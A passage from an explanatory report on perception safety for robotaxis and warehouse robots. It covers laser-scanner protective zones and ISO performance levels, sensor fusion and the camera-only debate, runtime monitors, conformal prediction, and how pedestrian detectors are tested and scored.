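With s at 2 metres, u at 2.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the speed limit is 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. Either cutting the delay to 0.3 seconds or passing half a metre farther from the parked cars raises the limit to 13 mph. If the child runs at 4 metres per second, no speed is safe with the half-second delay, and slowing down can only reduce the harm.

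This creates two more requirements for perception. The system has to report which areas it can't see, because the planner can't slow down for a gap it treats as empty. It also has to recognise signs that a child may be hidden there, such as a school or other children. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

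### How the analysis goes wrong

Analysts can leave out common conditions. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones followed several incidents in which its cars drove past closed ramps, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Roadworks are routine on freeways, so any list of operating conditions that includes freeways needs an entry for closed ramps. It is not public whether Waymo's analysis omitted closed ramps or included them and the software failed to handle them.

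Vague limits are harder to notice than missing ones because the specification still has an entry for them. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements for their motorway detector, which they present as a proof of concept. One allows accuracy to fall by less than 1% in "light-moderate weather conditions". Two testers could disagree about whether a given shower counts, and a developer could decide after seeing the results. A limit of rain up to 4 millimetres an hour, with visibility of at least 200 metres, would leave less room for either problem.

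Precise numbers can also conflict. Another of the nine requires at least 99% accuracy and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the detector makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. If "one false classification" means one continuous episode, the requirement needs a limit on how long the episode may last, because 99% accuracy would allow six minutes, in which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 10 km.

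The paper gives an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. One false classification in ten hours at 100 km/h is one per thousand kilometres, so to meet that target the driver and the rest of the system would have to prevent harm from 999 of every 1,000 false classifications.

Some gaps appear only when the requirements are read together. For example, the detector must tolerate position errors of up to 5 metres, a self-check acts when the error exceeds 10 metres, and a further rule catches drift of more than 3 metres within 30 seconds. A steady error of 7 metres is more than the detector has to tolerate, but neither check catches it. An error that size could place a car on the wrong one of two parallel roads.

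Rare situations are the hardest to list in a hazard analysis. In December 2025 a power cut hit much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars blocked streets until the company suspended its service, according to KQED. An analysis that considers a single vehicle would rate a car hesitating at a dark traffic light as a minor delay. Many cars hesitating at once can block a fire engine, so the analysis also needs to include events that involve the whole fleet.

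## Sensors, independent safety channels and runtime monitors

No trained model meets every requirement in every condition, so designers need ways to keep its errors from harming people. They can add a separate safety channel that does not depend on the model, and they can combine several kinds of sensor so that one detects what another misses. They can also add runtime monitors that slow or stop the machine when its perception becomes unreliable. Warehouse robots depend mostly on the separate channel. Robotaxis depend mostly on the other two methods, because they travel too fast for the kind of channel used in warehouses.

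### A channel that can always stop the robot

Many warehouse robots navigate with cameras and a trained model, while a laser scanner with its own connection to the brakes monitors the floor around them. If anything solid enters a set area, the scanner stops the robot, however the model has classified the object. If the model classifies a worker's legs as a shadow, for example, the robot stops for a few seconds instead of injuring the worker.

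This arrangement depends on the scanner, the controller and the brakes all working. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls on machinery, grades them into five performance levels (PL) by how rarely they fail. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the failure rate for each level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Highest permitted rate, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|
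| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

A dangerous failure leaves the protection unable to act. A scanner fault that stops the robot is a safe failure and does not count towards the PL d limit. A thousand robots that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulate 6 million hours, so at PL d up to six robots could lose their protection in a year. Such a failure injures someone only if they are in the robot's way before anybody finds the fault.

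According to IFA (2017), the safety institute of Germany's accident insurers, designers reach a given performance level (PL) by using long-lived components, self-tests and duplicate channels. Like an ASIL, a PL covers only faults, so a PL d certificate doesn't show that a scanner would detect a hand below its beam.

ISO 3691-4 applies these levels to driverless industrial trucks, which include both AGVs and autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023). The previous edition set a minimum level for each of 27 safety functions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). It required at least PL d for detecting people and controlling the brakes, and at least PL b for the parking brake. An older European standard, EN 1525, required only that the sensors send a signal that could stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before any rigid part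 of it or its load touches a stationary person, so the manufacturer has to test the sensors and brakes together.

A truck sometimes has to switch off its detection, for example to dock against a conveyor that would otherwise trigger a stop. In that case the 2020 edition limits the truck to 0.3 metres per second and requires markings or extra warnings on the floor. At that speed a two-tonne truck has 90 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 2,250 joules at 1.5 metres per second.

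### Sizing the protective zone

The German sensor maker SICK's manual *S300 Mini* (2022) describes a safety laser scanner whose rotating mirror sweeps a beam across 270 degrees in half-degree steps. At 3 metres, neighbouring beams are 2.6 centimetres apart, close enough to hit a leg. The installer draws a protective zone in software. When an object enters it, the scanner switches off its output and the vehicle stops.

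The zone must be at least as long as the vehicle's stopping distance. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.45 + 1.125 ≈ 1.6 m.

SICK then adds several margins.

| Margin | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General | 10 cm | Error in measuring distance |
| Reflections | 20 cm | A strong reflector less than 1 metre beyond the zone's edge |
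| Feet | 15 cm | The beam hits the leg, but the toes are in front of it; applies if the vehicle's ground clearance is under 12 cm |
| Brake wear | From the vehicle's documents | Worn brakes need more distance |

With the first three margins, the zone is just over 2 metres long. If wear reduces the braking force by a fifth, the braking distance grows by 28 centimetres and the zone must be 2.3 metres long.

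The first three margins also apply to each side, so a robot 0.8 metres wide needs a zone 1.7 metres wide. In an aisle 1.6 metres wide, the racks would fall inside the zone and constantly stop the robot, which tempts installers to narrow the zone. IFA's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a study of vehicles at transfer stations and in narrow aisles, found that users often ignored the extra distances or poorly understood how scanners work. An assessor should ask for the calculation and repeat it with measured stopping distances.

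The formula assumes that the person stands still. SICK's manual states this assumption and justifies it on the grounds that people recognise the danger and stop. If someone looking at a phone instead walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the zone is 1.8 metres long, the two collide about 0.6 seconds after the person enters the zone, while the robot is still moving at about 1.2 metres per second. TÜV Rheinland notes that the standard does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. The convention for fixed machines is stricter, as designers assume that a person keeps walking at 1.6 metres per second, and DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, applies the same speed to three-dimensional zones.

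### Where the method stops working

At 3 metres per second, the same robot needs 5.4 metres before any margins are added, but the S300 Mini's protective zone reaches at most 3 metres. With all three fixed margins included, that range limits the robot to about 2 metres per second. Larger scanners reach up to about 9 metres, far less than the 36 metres a car needs to stop at 40 mph.

A robot can use a short zone at low speed and a longer one at high speed. The sensors used to select the zone then need the same safety level as the stop itself, because a wrong speed reading would make the robot use the short zone at full speed. SICK recommends two independent wheel sensors and warns that a person may already be standing inside the longer zone when the robot switches to it.

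SICK tells installers to keep the scanner's beam within 20 centimetres of the floor, because a higher one can miss someone lying down. A beam that low does not detect raised forks or overhanging loads.

The main difficulty outdoors is false stops. According to the S300 Mini's manual, users should keep the area free of smoke, fog and vapour and prevent sunlight from dazzling the scanner, since these can cause unintended shutdowns. A delivery robot that stopped for each patch of fog would be of little use. According to TÜV Rheinland, ISO 3691-4 sets no clear limit on outdoor use but calls for an extra assessment when conditions fall outside its normal climate range of −20 °C to 40 °C.

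The separate channel also slows the work. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* points out that speed limits meant to protect people apply even when nobody is in the area. A vehicle limited to 1.5 metres per second takes 40 seconds to travel an empty 60-metre aisle, compared with 20 seconds at 3 metres per second.

### Safety-rated sensors in three dimensions

Sensors that measure a whole volume can detect raised forks and overhanging loads. SICK's safeVisionary2 is a depth camera that times reflected light. SICK (2023) described it as the first such camera to reach PL c, and Clayton Engineering's *Safety camera sensors safeVisionary2* (2023) lists a protective zone of up to 4 metres. PL c permits up to three times as many dangerous failures as PL d, so the camera can't replace the main scanner on a truck that needs PL d for detecting people. It can monitor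 the space above the scanner's beam if the risk assessment allows PL c there.

Other makers have since reached PL d with different methods. In July 2026, Sonair announced a three-dimensional ultrasonic sensor rated PL d and said its rate of dangerous failures is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, according to Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*. For heavy outdoor vehicles, Pepperl+Fuchs sells radar and ultrasonic sensors that reach PL c on their own and PL d in a two-channel design.

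Robot arms are getting similar protection. Mantis Robotics (2026) builds distance sensing into an arm with PL d safety functions, so the arm can work at speed without a fence. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) describes a system that slows an existing arm as a person approaches and stops it if the person comes too close.

All of these products measure how near an object is without recognising it, so a stray box stops the robot just as a worker would. A trained model could tell the two apart, but certifying one for this job is much harder. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, writes in a white paper on person detection that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical industrial settings. Chip makers are trying to change that. NVIDIA launched a safety platform for robots in June 2026, and Agility,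 which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its person-detection system. Even if the computer is safe, developers still have to prove the model's detection rate. A standard for AI in functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development.

### Combining several kinds of sensor

At road speeds, designers try to make it unlikely that every sensor misses the same person. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 100 approaches and a lidar also misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the pedestrian in 1 of every 10,000 approaches (0.01 × 0.01). A third independent sensor with the same miss rate would reduce this to 1 in a million.

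If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects all the sensors, such as dense fog or mud from the same puddle, both sensors fail together from that cause in 0.1% of approaches and by coincidence in another 0.008%. The total is about 1 in 925, eleven times worse than the independent figure. The third sensor only improves it to about 1 in 1,000. Once a shared cause dominates, adding sensors helps little, so money is better spent on removing the cause.

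A list of sensors often does not show what could cause them to fail together. Two sensors may share a power supply or a clock. A single model may combine their data, so that a gap in its training affects both. Uber's radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg in time, but one tracker processed their detections and discarded her tracking history.

For machinery, ISO 13849-1 includes a scoring test for causes that could make both safety channels fail together. According to IFA, these causes include contamination, overheating and short circuits, and a design needs at least 65 of 100 points across eight measures. Using different technologies for the two channels earns 20 points, and separating their wiring earns 15. The score shows that designers considered shared causes, but it can't be converted into the probability that two sensors will both fail on a foggy road.

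The gain also depends on how the software combines the sensors' reports. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses only the people whom both miss, but it also brakes for either sensor's false detections. If it brakes only when both agree, false braking becomes rare, but the car misses nearly 2% of pedestrians, about twice as many as with one sensor.

### Whether cameras alone are enough

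Tesla objects to radar and lidar partly because sensors are difficult to combine. When the company dropped radar in 2021, Elon Musk wrote in a post reproduced in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Radar echoes from bridges and signs can look like obstacles, so a system that relies on them brakes unnecessarily. In August 2025 Musk wrote that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", because the software has to choose which sensor to use when they disagree. He also argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough.

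Cost and data both give Tesla reasons to rely on cameras alone. Adding $1,000 of sensors to each car would cost Waymo $4 million for its present fleet and Tesla $1 billion for every million cars. Tesla also gets training images from the cameras in its customers' cars, and it would start with no such data for a new sensor.

Tesla addresses glare with direct photon counting, which it says gives its model the camera's raw light readings. Cameras normally compress these readings into a picture that suits human eyes, and that step can wash out a pedestrian in front of a low sun. Using the raw readings can keep detail that compression would lose, but not where the light has saturated the sensor.

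Supporters of lidar and radar reply that these sensors measure things a camera has to infer. Lidar measures distance in the dark, and radar works through fog and dust. Jalopnik argues that a car need not be limited to human senses, and human drivers crash in fog too. The contention argument is also weaker than it sounds, because a disagreement between sensors is useful information. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the car can slow down until the two agree. A camera-only car would not get that warning and might drive on at full speed.

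Lidar's cost matters less than it did, since the Chinese manufacturer Hesai was offering a lidar for cars at around $200 by 2025. Waymo opened freeway trips to passengers in November 2025, three months after Musk claimed in the August post that sensor conflicts were why its cars could not drive on freeways.

In March 2025 the YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot and a car with lidar at a child-sized dummy. The lidar car stopped every time. The Tesla stopped in clear conditions and in front of bright lights, but it drove through the dummy in thick fog and in a heavy spray of water, and also drove through a wall painted to look like the road. Rober did not use Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance, and a few staged runs can't show how often either car would fail.

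In July the Chinese car site Dongchedi tested 36 cars with driver assistance in six dangerous motorway situations. A Tesla Model 3 and a Model X did best, each passing five, although several rivals had lidar. The result shows that lidar doesn't make a car safe by itself. The site tested whole systems, so good planning could make up for weaker sensing. Neither test shows which set of sensors leads to fewer injuries over millions of miles.

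The field evidence in 2026 is worse for camera-only vehicles in one respect, because the nine low-visibility crashes in NHTSA's Tesla investigation happened in conditions that affect radar much less. Extra sensors do not guarantee safety, though, since a Zoox robotaxi with lidar and radar still drove into smoke.

Tesla may hold better evidence. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA mentions an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and asks for the test records behind it. It also asks for any reduced-visibility tests from before and after the switch to cameras alone, and for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Comparing those distances with the stopping distance at each speed would answer most of the question. The switch is also hard to reverse because, according to Jalopnik, Teslas built since then have no radar that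 a recall could turn back on.

### Checking the perception system while it runs

A runtime monitor only has to detect that the perception system may be missing a pedestrian, which is sometimes easier than detecting the pedestrian.

The simplest monitors check visibility. Software can measure the contrast of the image, look for a blurred patch that stays in the same place while the scene moves, or measure how far ahead it can detect lane markings. If it can detect them only up to 30 metres ahead and the car needs 54 metres to stop, the car is going too fast. The lane-marking check fails on an unmarked road, or where the markings are clear but a grey truck blends into grey haze.

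**Unfamiliar input.** A second kind of monitor checks how closely each image resembles the training data. One method trains a network to compress and rebuild ordinary road images. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image triggers an alarm. Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested a monitor of this type, SelfOracle, in simulation in 2020. It predicted 77% of a driving model's failures up to six seconds ahead. This kind of monitor raises no alarm when the detector misses a person in an image that looks ordinary.

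Some runtime monitors estimate how uncertain the model is. Developers may train five versions of a detector and treat disagreement among them as a warning, which can take up to five times the computation. The versions usually learn from the same data, so they can all be wrong with high confidence about a posture missing from that data.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines measured rain, fog and light with uncertainty about the model and its data to estimate how reliable an automated parking system's detector is at each moment. The paper also uses software to learn limits on the operating conditions from simulated runs. One learned limit, for speeds above about 57 km/h in heavy rain, accepts fog with visibility below 2.6 km and rejects clearer air. This is backwards, probably because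 of gaps in the simulated runs, so an engineer should check every learned limit before a machine relies on it.

Consistency checks flag outputs that are physically impossible or that conflict with each other. For example, a pedestrian who was 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago cannot have vanished from an open road, and lidar points in a space that the camera model classifies as empty need an explanation. These checks take little computation and need no training data, but they cannot catch a person whom every part of the system has missed from the start, because there is no conflict to detect.

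### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's estimates into ranges that contain the truth at a rate the designer chooses. Suppose a camera system estimates the distance to pedestrians, and the dangerous error is placing them too far away. The designer takes n examples that the model has not trained on, with the true distance known, and computes for each one

s = estimated distance − true distance.

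The designer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position k, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate that the designer will accept. Call that error q. With 999 examples and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th error is 3.2 metres, the car treats a pedestrian whom it places at 40 metres as possibly being at 36.8 metres. The guarantee is

P(true distance ≥ estimated distance − q) ≥ 1 − α.

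The guarantee holds for any model, because a bad model produces a larger q. It needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the new case could have come from the same pool as the n examples, in any order. If the designer collected the examples in Phoenix and the car is now driving in Boston snow, the guarantee no longer applies.

Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all conditions. Suppose 90% of driving is by day, with 99.9% of the ranges correct, and 10% is at night, with only 91% correct. Overall, 99% of the ranges are still correct. Designers can calibrate day and night separately, but this takes more examples. Very low error rates are impractical, because at one error in a million, k exceeds n unless there are at least 999,999 examples. The method also doesn't help when the system fails to detect a pedestrian, because there is no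 estimate to adjust.

### How well monitors work

Few studies have measured what happens when a monitor changes how a vehicle drives. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) did so in simulation in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, testing a cruise control that uses two trained vision models to follow another car and keep its lane in several kinds of weather. They first trained a separate network to work out which real situations could have produced a given camera reading. While driving, the controller acts on the most dangerous of these. For example, if the reading is 30 metres to the car ahead but the true distance could be 22, the controller brakes as if the car were 22 metres away.

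Miao and colleagues tested this on 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system had broken a safety limit. The correction kept 33 of them (73%) safe and lengthened the corrected trips by an average of 2.8%. It failed in the other 12, where the second network's set of possible situations did not always include the real one. Any learned safeguard has this weakness, because its own data can have gaps. The 73% is the share of these failures that the correction prevented, not an overall safety rate.

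False alarms are the harder limit on runtime monitors in road vehicles. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, and one moment in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million moments, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 normal ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is real. At ten checks a second, the car would have about 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring ten alarms in a row removes most of them but takes a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres.

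An assessor needs to know what share of dangerous moments a monitor catches, how many false alarms it raises per hour of driving, and how long it takes to raise an alarm after a problem starts. A developer who reports only the first figure can improve it by letting the other two get worse.

### What the machine does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the machine can respond safely. The best first response is often to slow down. On a wet road, a car that can detect objects only 30 metres ahead can stop in time from 49 km/h if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. Slowing also gives a blinding condition time to pass, as when a car rounds a bend and leaves the glare.

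If the problem persists, the machine must reach a minimal risk condition. For Level 3 cars, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before the car starts to stop by itself, and it limits that braking to 4 metres per second squared. At 110 km/h the car travels about 300 metres in those 10 seconds. It must drive that distance safely on whatever sensors still work, so the backup has to be ready before the main system fails.

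The condition that makes a vehicle stop can also make stopping dangerous. Suppose fog blinds a car's cameras and the car stops in its lane on a motorway. A driver approaching from behind at 110 km/h needs about 113 metres to stop, including the distance travelled during a 1.5-second reaction time. If the fog limits visibility to 60 metres, that driver hits the stationary car at about 98 km/h. Stopping on the shoulder is safer, but to get there the car must detect the edge of the road and anyone standing on the shoulder, using sensors it can no longer rely on. Designers can have the car store its last reliable map of the shoulder, or have it use radar and lidar to get there.

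The right response also depends on what has just happened. After a collision, a vehicle is safest staying still, as the Cruise case showed, unless it is on a railway crossing or on fire. A warehouse vehicle that locks its brakes after pinning someone keeps that person trapped, so staff need a way to release the brakes by hand.

A drone that can no longer rely on its sensors cannot park, as a ground vehicle can. It can hover only as long as its battery lasts, and then has to land on ground it may no longer be able to check. Operators can prepare for this by choosing clear landing spots along the route before take-off.

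A delivery robot can't safely stop on a crossing, so it should test its sensors and battery at the kerb and set off only if it could still reach the other side after a single failure. If any check fails, it should wait on the pavement, clear of the kerb ramp.

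## Testing the perception model

Safety channels and monitors limit the harm from a vision model's errors, but developers still have to measure how often the model is wrong and which people it fails to detect. They run it on images in which people have marked the objects, and compare the boxes it draws around objects with those marks. The results depend as much on the choice of images as on the model.

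### Choosing and labelling the images

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets out a life cycle for datasets that runs from requirements through design and checking to maintenance. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to an example car that has to detect stop signs on British roads. The safety requirement is that the model detects a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it.

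The test images have to cover the operating conditions, so Hawkins lists six things that vary. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, while ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden have three each. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. Spread evenly, that would be about 30 images per combination, or less than one per kind of sign in each combination. Heavy rain is too rare in the real images, so the developers use software to add synthetic rain. A good score on those images shows that the model can handle synthetic rain, but not necessarily real rain.

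The test images also have to match what the machine's own camera records. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reports that a standard person detector found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in another when run on video from cameras mounted high above pedestrians. A delivery drone or a camera on a warehouse ceiling has a similar view, so a good score on street-level images does not show that a detector will work on either.

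Hawkins keeps three sets of images separate. Developers train the model on one and use another to choose between candidate models. People who took no part in development put together the third, the verification set, for the final test. They add hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Someone must then label every image by drawing a box around each object. Hawkins has the labellers trained and checks a random sample of their boxes, but this check does not reveal people the labellers missed. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) notes that finding them requires scanning the whole image. That project corrected the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Experts then checked 200 random images and found only two people who were arguably missing from the labels, so careful labelling can work.

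People who are barely visible are hard to label reliably. For *GateTrace* (2026), two annotators reviewed a sample of labelled crossings by people in crowds. At first they both confirmed only 18 of the 34 low-visibility crossings, and 25 after discussing their disagreements. Removing doubtful cases makes a test set cleaner but also easier, so developers should report results for those cases separately.

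### Measuring coverage

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a way to count the situations a test set covers. They list 22 things that can degrade a camera's image, sorted into five groups, and give each two or three states. For example, a lens can have no scratches, minor scratches or scratches bad enough to impair detection. They then combine the states within each group and remove contradictory combinations.

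| Group | Examples | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Misaligned sensor, impure lens | 72 |
| Changes over time | Ageing electronics, vibrating mount | 36 |
| Use | Scratches, dirt, a knock to the vehicle | 108 |
| Environment | Saturated sensor, extreme temperature, low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Distortion by the windscreen, unstable power | 24 |

Each situation becomes part of a requirement. For example, the model must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away when the lens has minor scratches and everything else is normal. If a test set has images for 240 of the 252 situations, it covers 95% of them, and the testers can name the 12 that are missing.

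This is a position paper, and the researchers did not test a model. Their grids also don't combine conditions from different groups. For example, no grid pairs a scratched lens ("use") with a sensor saturated by low sun ("environment"), although a scratch may matter most in low sun. Combining all five groups would give about 81 million situations, so engineers have to use judgement to choose the dangerous pairs.

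Testing one image per situation also gives little information about the miss rate. If a model misses 1% of people, the chance that it finds 300 in a row is about 5%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, testers therefore need to test the model on about 300 different people without a miss. Doing this for each of 252 situations would take about 75,600 people.

### Precision, recall and average precision

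A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5.

**Precision** is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and **recall** is the share of real objects it finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Suppose a test set contains five pedestrians and the model returns six boxes, sorted here by score.

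| Box | Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.80 | No | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.55 | No | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision at each correct box, with 0 counted for each pedestrian the model never finds: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all object categories, and often over several IoU limits.

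A machine runs at one threshold, though, and mAP combines results from all of them. With a threshold of 0.5, the model in the table finds three of the five pedestrians. An assessor should therefore ask for the recall at the machine's threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the best detector's miss rate from 1% to 11%, and another's from 7% to 61%.

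Hawkins translates the stop-sign requirement into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and notes that developers must justify that this threshold is strict enough. It may be too low, because a model that finds 90% of the signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, but the safety requirement is to find 95%.

*ROD-Dataset* (2026), a collection of pavement-level images for warning visually impaired pedestrians of obstacles, uses recall as its main measure because a user can ignore a false warning. But a false detection can make a car or robotaxi brake in front of a motorcycle, so testers of these vehicles need to measure precision as well as recall.

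### What a high average hides

A high overall score can hide poor results in one category. A detector with an average precision of 0.98 in nine categories and 0.20 in the tenth has a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90. In *ROD-Dataset*, people and cars make up 36% of the labelled objects in the test images, so a model could miss every fire hydrant and still have a good overall recall. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be even more misleading. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) reports 95% accuracy for a model that looks for stairs, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.18. Most images contain no stairs, and the model usually answered that there were none.

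Detectors also miss some groups of pedestrians more often than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled the age, gender and skin tone of people in 8,311 street images and ran eight detectors on them. On average, the share of children missed was 20.14% higher than the share of adults missed. The gap between men and women was 1.19%, though women were missed more often at night, and the gap between darker and lighter skin was 0.44%. The skin-tone result is less certain than the age result because it rests on 3,513 labels from one dataset. The study excluded people less than 50 pixels tall or mostly hidden, so these figures do not describe detection at long range.

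Detection also depends on which way a pedestrian is facing and which joints are hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.25, detectors missed 22% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than from behind, and people crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side. A hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by about 21 points, compared with 12 for a hidden wrist, elbow or shoulder. These detectors are therefore more likely to miss a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, which hide the legs.

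A pedestrian's clothing can prevent a car's automatic emergency braking from working. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards a moving dummy at night, under different street lighting. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials, but the rate varied widely between them. The Subaru hit it once in 53 trials, the Honda in 84% of its trials and the Mazda in 88%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, though both slowed in some trials when it wore the same clothes without strips. The strips may have broken up the outline of a person.

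In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), four cars avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60% of night runs, up from 0% in 2019. Reflective clothing like road workers wear improved avoidance at night in some cars but made at least one fail to detect the dummy at all. Warehouse workers often wear reflective clothing too, so a test set for a warehouse robot needs many examples of people wearing it.

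### From frames to encounters

Most of these scores measure performance on single images (frames), but the requirement should apply to each encounter, meaning the whole approach to a pedestrian. Suppose a model fails to detect a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses a pedestrian in all ten frames of an encounter is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

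If one pedestrian in 1,000 is of a kind that the model misses in every frame, such as someone in an unusual posture, the model misses 1 encounter in 1,000, which is ten billion times worse. Yet the share of frames missed rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%. Hawkins's stop-sign requirement has the same weakness because it is set per frame.

Missed detections come in runs because the cause, such as glare or a parked van, lasts for more than one frame. *The missing link* (2021), which links perception tests to a safety case, treats frames as independent only within a stated condition, such as rain. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that, in simulations of a car following another vehicle, raising the detection rate above about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.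 In the example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

*GateTrace* scores tracking programs on whole crossings rather than single frames. Among the crossings that both annotators initially confirmed, ByteTrack missed 8 of 18 at low visibility and none of 18 at high visibility. Frame scores ranked trackers in much the same order as crossing scores, with a clear disagreement in only 3 of 56 comparisons. They are therefore useful for choosing a tracker, but do not show how many people it will miss altogether. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) measures how often a tracker recognises someone as the same person after the detector loses them and finds them again, counting only people the detector had found for at least half a second before losing them.

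A test set contains far fewer encounters than images. Showing with 95% confidence that a model misses pedestrians in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters requires about 3,000 encounters with different pedestrians and no misses. Ten frames of each pedestrian give 30,000 images, but these still count as only 3,000 encounters.

### Weighting errors by danger

The score in *EPSM* (2025) weights each object a perception model misses by how soon a collision would happen and how badly it would hurt someone. A person 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 2 seconds from a collision, so missing them counts far more than missing a parked car on a side street. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) shows that such a score can reverse a ranking of detectors. In a motorway scene, one detector found the fewest objects but the most of those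 that a car might hit.

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) score a model on whether the box it predicts covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. If a truck is 20 metres ahead, placing it at 22 metres is the same size of error as placing it at 18, but only the 22-metre error could make the car brake too late. They compared several scores with the collision rate in simulation. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP and 0.93 for a combined score that included theirs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

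Researchers also trained the detection part of an end-to-end driving model to avoid placing objects too far away. On recorded drives, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although its standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who compared only the standard scores would have chosen the model with the higher collision rate.

Designers still choose the weights. A score based on time to collision may give little weight to a child standing on the pavement, because the child is not on a collision course, even if they run into the road a second later.

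### Weather and damaged images

Testers can add fog, rain, blur or noise to ordinary images and increase the amount until the model fails. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model kept a mean average precision of 0.90 until the added haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale.

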